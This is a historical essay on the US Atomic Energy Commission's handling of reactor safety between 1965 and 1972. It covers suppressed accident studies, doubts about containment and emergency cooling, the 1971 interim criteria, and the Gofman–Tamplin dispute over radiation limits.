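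Beck suggested publishing a short summary without damage figures, then releasing the figures in a separate report some months later. A committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, wanted the AEC to disclose even less. The commissioners first heard about the problem in March 1965. One of them, John Palfrey, urged his colleagues to publish. The AEC was then considering whether to allow reactors in cities. Palfrey pointed out that if it did, it would be telling large populations to accept a risk that the manufacturers refused to bear, and that holding back the study would make this look even worse.

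He did not persuade them. On 18 June the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that major accidents were now "still more remote" but that their consequences "could be greater". Ramey persuaded the editors of *Nucleonics*, a trade journal, not to mention the Brookhaven work. When David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against the Bodega Bay plant, asked for a copy, Palfrey himself replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". In an October article in *The Nation*, Pesonen accused the AEC of abandoning or suppressing the study. By then Congress had extended the insurance law for ten years.

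Walker thinks engineers lost little from the decision, because a larger reactor with no working safeguards would obviously do more harm than a smaller one. He still calls it "inept as well as ill-advised". He seems right on both counts, but outsiders lost more than the engineers did. They never learned that the AEC had tried and failed to find a usable accident probability, which was a more important result than the estimate of 45,000 deaths.

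### The containment comes into doubt

Brookhaven had simply assumed a hole in the containment. Within months, the AEC's advisers began to worry that an accident could cause one.

*Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the AEC made public, pointed out that companies designed containments on the assumption that a sudden rupture of the pressure vessel was "incredible". If a vessel did burst, pieces of it might fly through the containment wall. The committee thought this very unlikely, but it asked for better inspection and for future designs that could survive a rupture, especially as plants moved closer to cities.

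The AEC attached its own statement to the letter, which it had never done before, and one industry representative asked, "Do they know something we don't know?" Over the next three years, the AEC and the manufacturers improved how companies built and inspected vessels, but made much less progress on ways to survive a rupture.

A bigger problem came up in the summer of 1966, when the ACRS was reviewing a third reactor at Dresden, Illinois, and a second one at Indian Point, north of New York City. The new Indian Point reactor would generate 916 megawatts of electricity, about three times as much as the existing one. In smaller plants, reactor experts trusted the containment to hold whatever came out of a melted core. But decay heat increases with reactor power, and vendors had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion.

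Committee members asked the companies what a melted core of this size would do, and got no satisfactory answer. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke about the fuel melting through the floor and on to China. Nobody had proved that a large molten core would breach the containment, but experts could no longer rule it out.

General Electric, the vendor for Dresden, had no way to deal with a melted core. It offered an extra water-flooding system to keep the core from melting. Westinghouse, the vendor for Indian Point, proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel but did not rely on it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards later agreed that the catcher "need not be an essential engineered safety feature".

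### The letter that the ACRS held back

The ACRS members disagreed about whether these changes were enough. They agreed to approve both plants with improved emergency cooling and to send the AEC a strongly worded letter. In the draft, they asked for more reliable emergency cooling and for designs that could withstand a melted core if that cooling failed. They wanted both to reach "a high state of development" within two years, mainly for the sake of plants near cities.

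The committee showed the draft to Harold Price, who passed it to the commissioners. On 8 September 1966 they asked the ACRS not to send it. They worried the public would misunderstand it, and the Indian Point plant already had opponents. Seaborg offered to set up a task force on core melting and emergency cooling instead. Some members protested that they had approved the two plants on the understanding that the letter would go out, but the committee gave way. It hoped the task force would do some good and did not want to look hostile to the industry.

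The public hearing on Indian Point opened six days later. Anyone there could read the committee's report on that plant, which stressed the importance of emergency cooling, but not the draft letter on the general problem. On 12 October the committee sent a milder letter, *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1966). The first item on its list covered research on large masses of molten fuel and asked the industry to study designs that could cope if emergency cooling failed. The letter no longer included the two-year target. Two days later, the AEC issued the construction permit for Indian Point.

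The regulatory staff thought the matter less urgent than the ACRS did. Utilities were ordering reactors faster than ever, and the staff had to get through the applications. The two groups also disagreed on principle. The ACRS was willing to accept a design in the countryside but ask for more safety equipment if the same design were built near a city. The staff believed that it would have to apply any requirement for one plant to all of them. It also opposed building reactors in cities for the foreseeable future, so it saw little reason to demand extra equipment for them.

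### The Ergen task force

Price appointed William Ergen, a safety expert from Oak Ridge and a former ACRS member, to chair the task force. Of the other eleven members, six came from the nuclear industry and five, like Ergen, came from national laboratories and research institutes that the AEC funded. The AEC asked them how to get "additional assurance" that emergency cooling would prevent melting, what a molten core would do, and whether designers could build a plant to cope with one. It wanted the answers in about two months, but the task force took a year.

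The members agreed that if emergency cooling failed after a loss of coolant, the containment would probably fail too. They disagreed about how much anyone knew about emergency cooling. The industry members were especially anxious not to cast doubt on plants that were already running or had permits. In December 1966 Ergen warned the ACRS that the task force's membership might make its report "too optimistic".

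In April, while the task force was still at work, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1967) told the head of the reactor development division that studies of emergency cooling included too little on fuel that had lost its original shape. This was a serious gap because distorted fuel is harder to cool.

When the task force completed a draft, Ergen and a minority of the members objected that the draft's conclusions "in many cases represent judgments rather than solid fact". They considered issuing a dissenting statement but dropped the idea when the majority agreed to some revisions. The AEC then asked for changes of its own. Seaborg remarked that the findings would "cause some excitement", and Ramey feared that some passages would cause alarm if people read them out of context. At the regulatory staff's urging, the task force put more emphasis on how carefully engineers designed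 reactors and how unlikely severe accidents were.

The AEC released the 226-page report in October 1967. The staff had drafted several press releases, and the commissioners picked the least informative. It announced that the task force had finished and that the study would be "of great value to the Commission", but gave no hint of the findings. The AEC also withdrew the report's WASH number, which made copies harder to get.

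The task force did admit, though not prominently, that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, nobody knew enough "to conclude with certainty" that existing containments would survive. Molten fuel might get through them in a few hours to a few days. According to Walker, this was the first time an official source had told the public that a loss-of-coolant accident could breach the containment. But the task force also wrote that "sufficient reliance" could be placed on emergency cooling to stop the core from melting, based on small laboratory experiments. Although the ACRS had particularly wanted designs that could survive a melted core, the task force recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on them.

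The bargain that averted the dissent had some benefits. The minority got changes into the text, and companies would have found it hard to dismiss the report's admission that containment might fail, because the report was unanimous and half the group's members came from industry. But readers saw a confident finding with caveats. They could not tell that some of the experts gave those caveats far more weight than others did, or that the chairman himself had doubted how firmly the evidence supported the conclusions. The ACRS had hidden a similar spread of opinion in its 1956 letter on the Fermi reactor. This time, the AEC also obtained more reassuring language in a second round of editing, after the minority had given up its dissent. A one-page dissent would have shown hearing boards and intervenors which claim most needed questioning.

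The regulatory staff was franker in its review for the ACRS. It agreed that spraying or flooding the core was satisfactory in principle. But when it considered whether the systems would work in a real accident, it wrote that "existing test data fall short of covering these areas adequately". It looked to LOFT and the supporting experiments to supply the missing evidence. ACRS members complained that the task force had avoided their main questions by declaring its confidence in existing designs. In February 1968 the committee thanked the task force for "a valuable service", told Seaborg it was disappointed to find so little on new designs, and asked again for a "vigorous" research programme.

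The task force had also concluded that fuel would not melt below the melting point of zirconium, without considering that the reaction with steam could make the cladding shatter at lower temperatures. Joseph Lieberman, who ran safety research in the reactor development division, told colleagues that same month that the safety margin of existing designs was "not large, at best", because the designs were all based on the assumption that the core would keep its shape.

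### Preventing accidents instead of containing them

By this time the AEC had changed its approach to safety, though it never announced a new policy. Because the containment might not survive a melted core, the emergency cooling had to stop the core from melting.

General Electric wanted to go further. Robert Richards, the executive who had complained about the cost of new equipment, mocked the AEC's "almost mystical belief that the containment provided protection". His company proposed adding so much spare emergency cooling that designers could assume the core would never suffer major damage, and relaxing the demands on the containment in return. It also wanted the AEC to judge plants by the probabilities of a whole range of accidents. The company made the good point that the official list of design accidents left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones.

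Beck replied that the company did not appreciate the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". Spare pumps help if one pump breaks down, but not if engineers have misjudged where the water will go, since all the pumps depend on that judgement.

The AEC refused to accept weaker containment in exchange for better cooling, but its draft design criteria moved partway towards General Electric's position. Under the 1965 draft, the containment had to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" for such a failure. The number of criteria rose from about two dozen to 70, and many required spare equipment and greater reliability.

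Weinberg later described how this changed the argument for nuclear power. Until 1966, experts could tell the public that the containment would hold even in the worst accident. Afterwards they had to concede that a disaster was possible and argue that its probability was tiny. To support that argument, they needed an estimate of that probability, which Beck had failed to get in 1965. The AEC did not seriously try again to calculate it until the Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s.

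The AEC also shifted its research from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling, a change that later reshaped the LOFT project. The Atomic Industrial Forum saw no need to study extreme accidents, because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

Meanwhile the AEC went on issuing construction permits. In September 1967 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1967) wrote to Price about keeping track of unresolved questions that affected all large water-cooled reactors, which it planned to follow up in the review of each new plant. Some older operating plants had "virtually no" emergency cooling, and the regulatory staff advised their owners to find out, as a top priority, whether their systems could withstand a loss-of-coolant accident.

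## 1967–1971: delayed experiments and failed emergency cooling tests

After 1967 the AEC depended on emergency cooling but had little evidence that it would work. In 1967 it was paying twenty-five contractors to run more than fifty safety projects, the biggest of which was LOFT, a test reactor in Idaho. But companies were already building the plants that depended on the results, and the people involved disagreed about whether they needed the results.

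### How much research was enough

When the AEC asked for comments on its research plans in 1967, Theodore Rockwell replied for a task force of the Atomic Industrial Forum. According to Walker, he complained that the work was slow, focused on very unlikely accidents, and never satisfied the regulatory staff or the ACRS. He reasonably asked the AEC to state, problem by problem, whether existing data were good enough to license a plant and, if not, what was missing. A year later the vendors told the AEC that their designs were safe enough without major new research. Rockwell also doubted that a main pipe would break cleanly in two in an instant, as the standard accident scenario assumed, because "things don't break that way".

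The ACRS wanted more research, and sooner. Its executive secretary, Raymond Fraley, wrote in March 1967 that it was hard to say "just how much margin, if any, exists" in the safeguards companies were proposing. The committee hoped for answers before the owners of plants under construction applied for operating licences.

The regulatory staff agreed with the vendors that the designs were basically sound, and with the ACRS that nobody could rule out a severe accident. Edson Case, who ran the AEC's reactor standards division, said engineers could extrapolate from existing plants to the larger ones, but the question was how much confidence to place in the results. The staff still would not hold up permits or licences to wait for data. Clifford Beck pointed out that the AEC had never been able to answer every safety question, partly because it assumed worse conditions than it expected. Conservative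 assumptions let a regulator act without an answer, provided it knows which conditions are worse and roughly how much worse to assume they will be.

The regulatory staff could ask for experiments, but Milton Shaw, head of the reactor development division, decided which ones to fund. His priority was the breeder, the type of reactor at the Fermi plant, which promised an almost unlimited supply of fuel. The commissioners and the Joint Committee shared his enthusiasm. Shaw's superior, George Kavanagh, told the Joint Committee in 1967 that researchers were always disappointed when regulators still had questions after an expensive experiment, and that regulators were always disappointed by how long the research took and by its answers. He still thought the arrangement worked well. The staff was less content, since it sometimes could not find out from Shaw's division what a project cost or when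 it would finish.

### LOFT falls behind

The Phillips Petroleum Company ran LOFT for the AEC. In September 1967 it planned to work up to the nuclear tests in stages:

| Stage | What the researchers would do | Planned dates |
|---|---|---|
| Semiscale blowdown tests | Let the water escape from a simple model with an electrically heated core | Finish by February 1969 |
| Semiscale emergency cooling tests | Inject emergency water at different rates and places | Finish by July 1969 |
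| LOFT without nuclear fuel | Check the small-scale results and the calculations on larger equipment | Before the nuclear tests |
| LOFT with nuclear fuel | Run the reactor for at least 20 hours, break a pipe and turn on the emergency cooling | May to December 1971 |
| LOFT with weakened cooling | Deliver the emergency water more slowly than designers intended | January to September 1972 |

Researchers were also writing computer programs to predict what would happen in an accident, and they could compare the predictions with the test results at each stage. These comparisons mattered as much as the tests, because any claim about a full-size plant would have to come from the programs.

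By early 1970 the AEC did not expect the nuclear tests to begin until late 1974. Part of the delay came from a change of purpose. LOFT's designers had meant to let an accident run its course without emergency cooling. In 1967 the AEC decided to test the cooling instead, and the redesign nearly stopped construction for two years. Shaw also blamed the contractor, Phillips, complaining in 1968 that it had poor management and had not hired the engineers it needed. Phillips denied having serious problems, but a new company, the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, soon took over most of the work.

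Shaw's own quality standards added to the delay. A nuclear plant had to comply with as many as 5,000 engineering standards, of which professional bodies had written only about 100 specifically for reactors. Shaw wanted to use LOFT to help develop the rest, and he feared that a bad component could spoil an experiment. Phillips, which was building LOFT, objected that the facility was meant to have an accident, and that commercial standards would require extensive redesign for little benefit. Both sides had a case, but regulators had to license plants in the meantime.

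Money was also short. The Johnson administration was paying for the Vietnam War and its social programmes, and in 1967 it told agencies to cut spending by 10%. The Bureau of the Budget asked why safety research should keep getting more expensive when the AEC was already licensing reactors in large numbers. The AEC replied that these were construction permits, and that it still had many safety questions to resolve before the plants could operate. The AEC did not get the increase it wanted, and Shaw moved some of his funds to the breeder. Spending on the safety of water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. LOFT's budget rose slightly, but its costs rose too. Other experiments stopped, and Idaho Nuclear laid off researchers.

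The AEC asked the vendors to pay for more of the work, and they refused. After one meeting, an ACRS staff member had the impression that the vendors thought whoever raised a safety question should pay for the answer. Some ACRS members expected uniquely valuable results from LOFT, while others doubted that the results would apply to large plants. In June 1970 one member told the trade journal *Nucleonics Week* that the committee would increasingly have to deal with problems "with less factual information on hand than we would like".

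### The emergency water misses the core

In November and December 1970, more than a year behind schedule, Idaho Nuclear ran four semiscale tests of emergency cooling. The researchers heated the model core, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out of the break without reaching the core. In February 1971 the company reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant". That month the AEC adopted a rule requiring every water-cooled plant to have "abundant emergency core cooling" (Judge Robinson, *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1975).

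Steam caused the tests to fail. They modelled a pressurised-water reactor, the type Westinghouse sold, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. In many such plants, the emergency water enters through the pipes that normally return water to the vessel. It has to run down a gap between the vessel wall and the core, then rise through the fuel from below. If one of the return pipes breaks, steam from the blowdown rushes up the gap towards the break and can sweep the descending emergency water out through it.

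Steam can also stop water from rising into the core after the blowdown, when little more than the weight of the water in the gap pushes it up. George Brockett, of Idaho Nuclear, put the height of that water at about 16 feet, which supplies about 7 pounds per square inch of pressure, roughly a fifth of the pressure in a car tyre. The first water to touch the hot fuel boils, and the steam has to escape through the rest of the cooling system. If it escapes too slowly and the pressure above the core rises by that much, the water stops rising. Engineers call this steam binding.

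The failed tests did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a power plant. The model's core was 9 inches tall, compared with 144 inches in a commercial reactor. It also had a single cooling loop, while plants had two to four, so in a plant some of the emergency water might reach the core through the unbroken loops.

The tests cast much more doubt on the calculations. The researchers had not expected the result, and they had used prediction methods similar to those that vendors used to show that full-size systems would work. If a program was wrong about a nine-inch core, there was little reason to trust it for a twelve-foot one. One scientist who worked on the tests said he was fairly sure that the core could be flooded but that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have". Anyone who dismissed the tests because the model was too small and simple had to be just as careful with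 successful small experiments, including those behind the Ergen task force's confidence in emergency cooling.

### Swollen and brittle cladding

Early in 1971, scientists at Oak Ridge reported another problem, which was that fuel rods could swell by more than 100% when a reactor lost pressure. Industry experiments had suggested that the swelling would not exceed 60%. Rods swell because the gas inside them pushes the hot, softened cladding outwards, and this leaves less room for water to flow between them.

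The vendors also claimed that the cladding would not fail as long as it stayed below 2,700°F (1,480°C). The Oak Ridge scientists found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F (1,370°C), or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F (1,070°C). The danger therefore depended on time as well as temperature. Brittleness would not be a major problem if emergency water cooled the core promptly, but the semiscale tests had just given people reason to doubt that it would.

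### The AEC tries to keep the results to itself

In March 1971 Harold Price told the ACRS that he did not know his regulatory staff's position. Several plants were awaiting permits or licences, and his staff was no longer sure it could testify "with reasonable assurance" that their emergency cooling was adequate. He gave a task force of senior staff a month to review the calculation methods, and he wanted no public discussion of the tests until it reported. Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer who had previously chaired the ACRS, chaired the task force.

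The timing was awkward because some regions were short of electricity and Senator John Pastore, the chairman of the Joint Committee, was complaining about licensing delays. Intervenors had already begun to question emergency cooling at hearings. The staff had five plants ready for a decision and dozens more behind them.

Hanauer soon learned that he could expect little help. Andrew Pressesky, who ran nuclear safety research under Shaw, told him that eight of the twelve Idaho researchers supporting LOFT would lose their jobs within months unless the AEC found more money. The researchers had also dismantled the semiscale model to build a better one, and they had no money to reassemble it. When Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?", Pressesky told him about the cladding.

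The law required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", but the AEC did not tell the committee about the tests. But rumours had circulated among scientists since February, and two members of the committee heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. Seaborg then hurriedly wrote to Pastore that the margins might be smaller than predicted. When the Joint Committee released his letter, intervenors demanded the details, and so did vendors, who did not know what to tell their customers. The *Washington Post* ran the story on its front page on 26 May. Some critics called for the AEC to shut all eleven operating plants.

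An ACRS subcommittee happened to meet the next day at O'Hare in Chicago, with members of the regulatory staff, Shaw's division and Idaho Nuclear. The minutes, *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1971), record franker views than anything the AEC was telling the public. Morris Rosen, of the regulatory staff, said that the more people learned about emergency cooling, the worse it looked. He said the computer programs could not predict what would happen if a large return pipe broke, and he did not think anyone could fix this within a year.

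Yet Rosen thought keeping reactors running until LOFT produced results was an acceptable risk. He worried less about an accident in the meantime than about the turmoil if those results forced companies to change their designs. When Harold Mangelsdorf, an ACRS member, asked whether he was predicting a catastrophe by 1974, Rosen said no, but added that the early history of reactors had not been good. His position was more moderate than the one either side took in public. He separated the question of whether the calculations were reliable from the question of whether the plants should shut down, which people often treated as the same.

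The meeting also showed how weak the research arrangements were. Pressesky agreed that emergency cooling was a serious question, but he still thought government spending on the safety of water-cooled reactors should fall, eventually to about $5 million a year, with industry contributing another $5 million. The committee that was supposed to coordinate his division with the regulatory staff had not met for a year. H. O. Monson, another ACRS member, noted that Pressesky's division said it existed to get regulators the information they needed, but reserved the right to decide which of those needs to meet.

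Hanauer did not see how the AEC could tell companies that research was necessary if it would license their plants without it. He suggested that one way to make the vendors responsive was to stop issuing licences. The budget officials had raised a similar point when they asked why the AEC needed research for reactors it was already willing to license. Walker observes that critics were now asking why the AEC was licensing reactors when it still needed the research.

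The publicity brought more funding. Seaborg took the unprecedented step of appealing directly to the budget office and got an additional $2 million, but Kavanagh thought the AEC needed $30 million or $40 million.

### The interim criteria of June 1971

Hanauer's task force could not finish in a month, and its members disagreed. Most of them thought their review generally confirmed that the designs were conservative. The others considered the computer programs unproven and unreliable on important questions, and wanted more experiments before anyone relied on them. The commissioners did not wait for a final report. On 19 June they announced interim criteria, effective immediately, based on the task force's preliminary findings. Robinson quotes the four limits that every water-cooled reactor had to meet in a loss-of-coolant accident:

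- the calculated temperature of the cladding must not exceed 2,300°F (1,260°C)
- no more than 1% of the cladding may react with water or steam
- the cladding must start to cool while the core still has a shape that water can cool, and before the metal becomes so brittle that it fails during or after the cooling
- the system must bring down the core temperature and remove decay heat for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires

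The limit applied to a calculated figure, so a company complied by running a computer program and getting a result below the limit, and the tests had just cast doubt on the programs. The AEC tried to compensate with conservative assumptions. Companies had to assume that any emergency water injected during the blowdown would miss the core, which meant losing a quarter to a third of the total supply. The staff also assumed that the largest pipe broke completely and that all the fuel rods became equally hot. These assumptions can make up for a somewhat inaccurate program, but they help less if the program leaves out something that happens in the accident.

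The Oak Ridge results also suggest that a plant could stay within the temperature limit and still end up with brittle cladding. A rough interpolation between the two results, assuming that the logarithm of the time to brittleness falls steadily as the temperature rises, gives significant brittleness after about six minutes at 2,300°F. The third criterion was supposed to rule out brittle cladding, but it set no numerical limit.

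Some plants had to run at lower power to comply, because that reduces decay heat. The expected reductions were 7 or 8% at the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida, and 2% at the second Indian Point reactor and the Robinson plant in South Carolina. *Nucleonics Week* reported a "shock wave" in the industry. Shaw thought the criteria were too conservative, but the vendors did not find them unreasonable.

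Plants licensed before 1968 had until July 1974 to make improvements. On 20 July 1971, Peter Morris wrote to Pacific Gas and Electric about what this meant for its Humboldt Bay plant in California, with copies to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The company had to analyse the plant's emergency cooling by January 1972 and, if it fell short, propose improvements by that July. In the meantime, it had to propose extra inspections, at least two methods of detecting leaks and tighter limits on leakage. These measures made a broken pipe less likely, but did nothing to cool the core if a pipe broke. On a slip attached to the letter, an official listed seven plants of this age and wrote that some "may meet" the criteria.

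The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had told the commissioners in June that the criteria were "an interim solution only". In its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972), the committee explained that some provisions were clearly conservative and others perhaps were not, but that together they were conservative enough for temporary use. It also wanted companies to change their designs to eliminate steam binding, even in new plants that already seemed to meet the criteria. Engineers had discussed this at O'Hare, where several favoured injecting water above the core. Pressesky believed that some German reactors already did so. Vendors of pressurised-water reactors had said they could not install sprays there because the control rod equipment was in the way.

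### Why the AEC was in a hurry

The Joint Committee was due to open hearings on licensing on 22 June, and the members of the AEC's licensing boards were due to meet later that month. The commissioners wanted an answer ready for both. They also had more than fifty plant applications under review, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder in an energy message to Congress. When Nixon asked about reactor safety at a cabinet meeting in April, Seaborg told him that the probability of an accident was "so small it's difficult to estimate". The AEC had tried and failed to estimate that probability in 1965, and had not shown that it was small.

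Walker wrote his history as an employee of the AEC's successor, the NRC, but he criticizes the AEC harshly. He argues that the commissioners let the research drift until a test went wrong, then panicked, tried to conceal the results and rushed out the criteria mainly for political reasons. He writes that they turned "a worrisome technical question" into "a public relations disaster", and that they could have waited for more data if technical questions had been their main concern.

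He is persuasive about the motives and the secrecy. The haste is easier to defend, because plants were already operating and waiting for more data would have kept them under weaker requirements. The regulatory staff also sincerely believed that the criteria left an acceptable margin. One member told the journal *Science* that until the research was complete, the staff would have to make decisions "with a certain lesser degree of cheerfulness".

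### The critics and the Indian Point board

The criteria did not satisfy the critics. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race, had recently intervened against an operating licence for the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. In July 1971 it published a report concluding that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in a loss-of-coolant accident. The report called for a halt to new operating licences and an independent assessment of the plants already running. The group had no new data, and "likely to fail" was a stronger claim than the semiscale results supported, but the report was easy to follow and reached network television.

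In its second report, in October, the group criticized the criteria themselves and made stronger arguments. It objected that 2,300°F was too high and that the computer programs were "highly inadequate". It also pointed out that the AEC was assuming the core would more or less keep its shape. Joseph Lieberman had warned his colleagues about this assumption in 1968, and the Oak Ridge swelling results had since made it look more doubtful.

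Some of the same objections came from inside the AEC's laboratories. William Cottrell directed the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge. He was not an opponent of nuclear power, and had thought the WASH-740 update too pessimistic. In December 1971 he wrote to the AEC that his staff doubted the temperature limit would prevent brittle cladding under all conditions, and did not see how the criteria would ensure that the core kept its shape. He accepted that "the wide gaps in our knowledge" made definitive criteria impossible, and offered to help improve the interim ones. He shared much of the Union's technical diagnosis but did not join its call to stop licensing.

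Walker thinks the public debate was unfair to the AEC. Critics focused on the failed tests and paid little attention to how poorly the semiscale model represented a real plant. Other experiments, including some on core sprays, had matched the predictions. Companies had improved their emergency cooling since 1966, the AEC was judging it against worst-case assumptions, and the agency could always order plants to run at lower power. He adds that a loss-of-coolant accident was unlikely and that the open questions eventually proved resolvable with time, money and effort.

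Most of these points are fair, but the favourable tests had gaps too. At O'Hare, David Okrent asked how many clean spray tests researchers had run with cladding made of the real zirconium alloy. Brockett replied that none had given information up to 2,200 or 2,300°F, the highest cladding temperature the AEC was about to allow.

The commissioners had wanted above all to reassure the licensing boards. But in December 1971 the board considering an operating licence for the second Indian Point reactor announced that it did not have enough information to grant one, given the uncertainties about emergency cooling and the interim criteria. The company had already built the reactor, one of the two whose size had led the ACRS to question the containment in 1966. Intervenors elsewhere could now challenge the criteria too. The AEC had already opened a rulemaking on 30 November to decide whether to make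 the criteria permanent, and some of its own engineers testified against them at the hearing that followed.

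## 1969–1972: two laboratory scientists dispute the radiation limits

While the AEC waited for tests of emergency cooling, it was arguing with two of its own laboratory scientists about the radioactive material that plants release in normal operation. Everyone agreed that high doses of radiation cause cancer, but nobody could measure the effect of very low doses. Estimates of the extra cancers in the United States each year ranged from less than one to 32,000.

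### Where the limits came from

Specialists measure radiation doses in rems, a unit that accounts for how different kinds of radiation affect the body. A millirem is a thousandth of a rem. In the early 1960s, people received about 150 millirem a year from natural sources such as cosmic rays and rocks.

Two independent groups of experts, one American and one international, recommended how much more was acceptable. Their limits were 5 rem a year for radiation workers and a tenth of that, 500 millirem, for individual members of the public. Walker calls that fraction rather arbitrary. For large populations they recommended an average of no more than 5 rem over thirty years, or about 170 millirem a year, mainly to limit inherited damage. The Federal Radiation Council, which advised the president and federal agencies, used the same figures, and the AEC's rules were similar.

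To be cautious, the experts assumed that no dose was completely safe. But until 1969 nobody in the debate had tried to estimate how much illness the limits would allow.

Most plants released far less radioactivity than the AEC permitted. In 1968, ten of the eleven operating power reactors kept the radioactivity in their waste water to no more than 20% of the limit, and all but one released less than 3.4% of the permitted gases. That July, Forrest Western, of the regulatory staff, proposed tightening the rules modestly. The following May, Minnesota tried to limit releases from the new Monticello plant to roughly 2 or 3% of what the AEC allowed. The courts later ruled that the state had no authority to do so, but by then the dispute had drawn national attention. Dean Abrahamson, a professor who led the campaign in Minnesota, persuaded two scientists at the AEC's Livermore laboratory in California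 to look into nuclear plants.

### Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman was a chemist and physician who had studied under the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg. From 1963 he ran a programme at Livermore on the health effects of fallout and other releases of radiation. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led one of its groups. In 1964 Gofman told a conference that measuring the effects of low doses would require following one to twenty million people for at least ten years.

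The two first clashed with the AEC over fallout. Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, had claimed that weapons tests had killed 375,000 American infants. Tamplin rejected most of his reasoning but calculated that fallout might have caused as many as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. John Totter, who headed the AEC's biology and medicine division, welcomed the criticism of Sternglass but disputed Tamplin's numbers.

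By Walker's account, Totter suggested that Tamplin send the estimates separately to a technical journal with expert referees. According to *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, a sympathetic account in The Nation, AEC officials told the pair to publish the criticism without any estimates. Either way, general readers would have seen only the criticism, which suited the AEC. Tamplin published both the criticism and the estimates in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December.

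### The calculation

In October 1969, Gofman and Tamplin told a symposium in San Francisco that if every American received 170 millirem a year for life, there would be 17,000 extra cancer cases each year. They wanted the limit cut by at least a factor of ten. The next month they repeated their case to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. In *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans* (1969), a written supplement to that testimony, they also attacked the radium studies that they considered a major foundation of the limits.

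A simplified version of the sum starts with the total dose, for a population of about 200 million:

0.17 rem × 200,000,000 people = 34,000,000 person-rem

A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or the same amount shared among several. Dividing the 17,000 cancers by this total gives the risk that the two men were in effect assuming:

17,000 ÷ 34,000,000 = 500 cancers per million person-rem, or one for every 2,000 person-rem

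In 1970 they raised the estimate to 32,000 cases, which implies about 940 cancers per million person-rem. They also argued that radiation could cause every major form of cancer, and they now wanted a limit of zero.

Specialists disputed the risk per person-rem, but not the size of the population. They estimated the risk from people who had received large doses, such as the survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. Among about 24,000 survivors who had received an average of 130 rem, some 120 extra cancers had developed by 1972. That is 38 per million person-rem, but many of the survivors were still alive, so analysts had to guess how many more cancers would follow. They then had to apply the result to a yearly dose more than 700 times smaller.

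Gofman and Tamplin extrapolated the risk in a straight line from high doses down to zero, so that each rem carried the same risk however slowly a person received it. The AEC's staff replied that strong signs, though no proof, suggested a dose does less harm when spread over a long time. If so, the straight line exaggerates the risk. Gofman and Tamplin answered that when nobody knows, the only responsible course is to take the most cautious view. The AEC could not easily object, since the experts who set its limits had also assumed there was no safe dose. Tamplin weakened the argument by wrongly telling audiences that the regulations assumed there was one.

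The dose in the calculation was hypothetical. Victor Bond, of Brookhaven National Laboratory, called it a "fictitious dose" given to a "fictitious population". The AEC applied its limits at the plant boundary and assumed that someone stood there outdoors all day, every day. It saw no way for the whole country to receive a dose near the limit. Commissioner Theos Thompson, a former ACRS member, estimated that all the plants then running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra cancer a year. Using Gofman and Tamplin's original risk figure, one cancer a year corresponds to an average dose of only 0.01 millirem per American.

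The difference in doses therefore mattered far more than the disagreement over risk. Gofman and Tamplin admitted that the public "has not received anywhere near" the limit from atomic energy. Their figure of 17,000 was an estimate of what the rules allowed, though readers could easily mistake it for a forecast. But they were right to ask why the AEC set the limit so high if most plants could operate at a few per cent of it.

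In the autumn of 1969, Thompson had given his fellow commissioners some reasons against stricter limits. He wanted a margin so that a plant with a temporary fault could keep supplying electricity. He also feared that stricter limits would spread to uranium mines and to Plowshare, the AEC's scheme for digging harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. These reasons concerned cost and convenience, and the AEC would have had trouble defending some of them in public.

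### How the specialists replied

Lauriston Taylor, president of the American group that recommended the limits, told Muskie that the two men had presented "no new data, new ideas, or new information". Totter pointed out that they had done no experiments of their own. Both criticisms were largely fair but irrelevant, because the dispute was about how to interpret existing data. Twenty-nine radiation experts signed a petition defending the standards. The journal *Science* reported in February 1970 that most of the pair's assumptions "can be neither proved nor disproved", though their peers generally agreed that at least some were wrong. The AEC's *Response to Gofman and Tamplin*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1970, rejected the claim that the agency's standards were inadequate. Taylor's group finished a ten-year review in January 1971 and kept both public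 limits.

Gofman's harsh language hurt his cause with other scientists. He and Tamplin called Taylor's statement "fraudulent, hypocritical, and incompetent", and in March 1970 Gofman told an audience that there was "not a shred of honesty" in any AEC official.

He did not know that the commissioners had just tried to go further than he had first asked. On 20 February, with only Thompson dissenting, they voted for design goals of 1 to 2% of the existing limits for waste water and 3 to 6% for gases. Two leading members of the Joint Committee, Chet Holifield and Craig Hosmer, objected. Holifield had spent months defending the old standards, and he threatened to stop supporting the AEC in Congress. The commissioners backed down and announced only that plants must keep releases "as low as practicable", without numerical goals. To the public, the AEC appeared to be resisting its critics, although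 its own regulatory staff had been arguing for deeper cuts than the critics were.

### What happened to the two men

The commissioners had considered making laboratory scientists clear their public statements with the AEC. Seaborg argued against it, and they agreed to leave criticism to other scientists.

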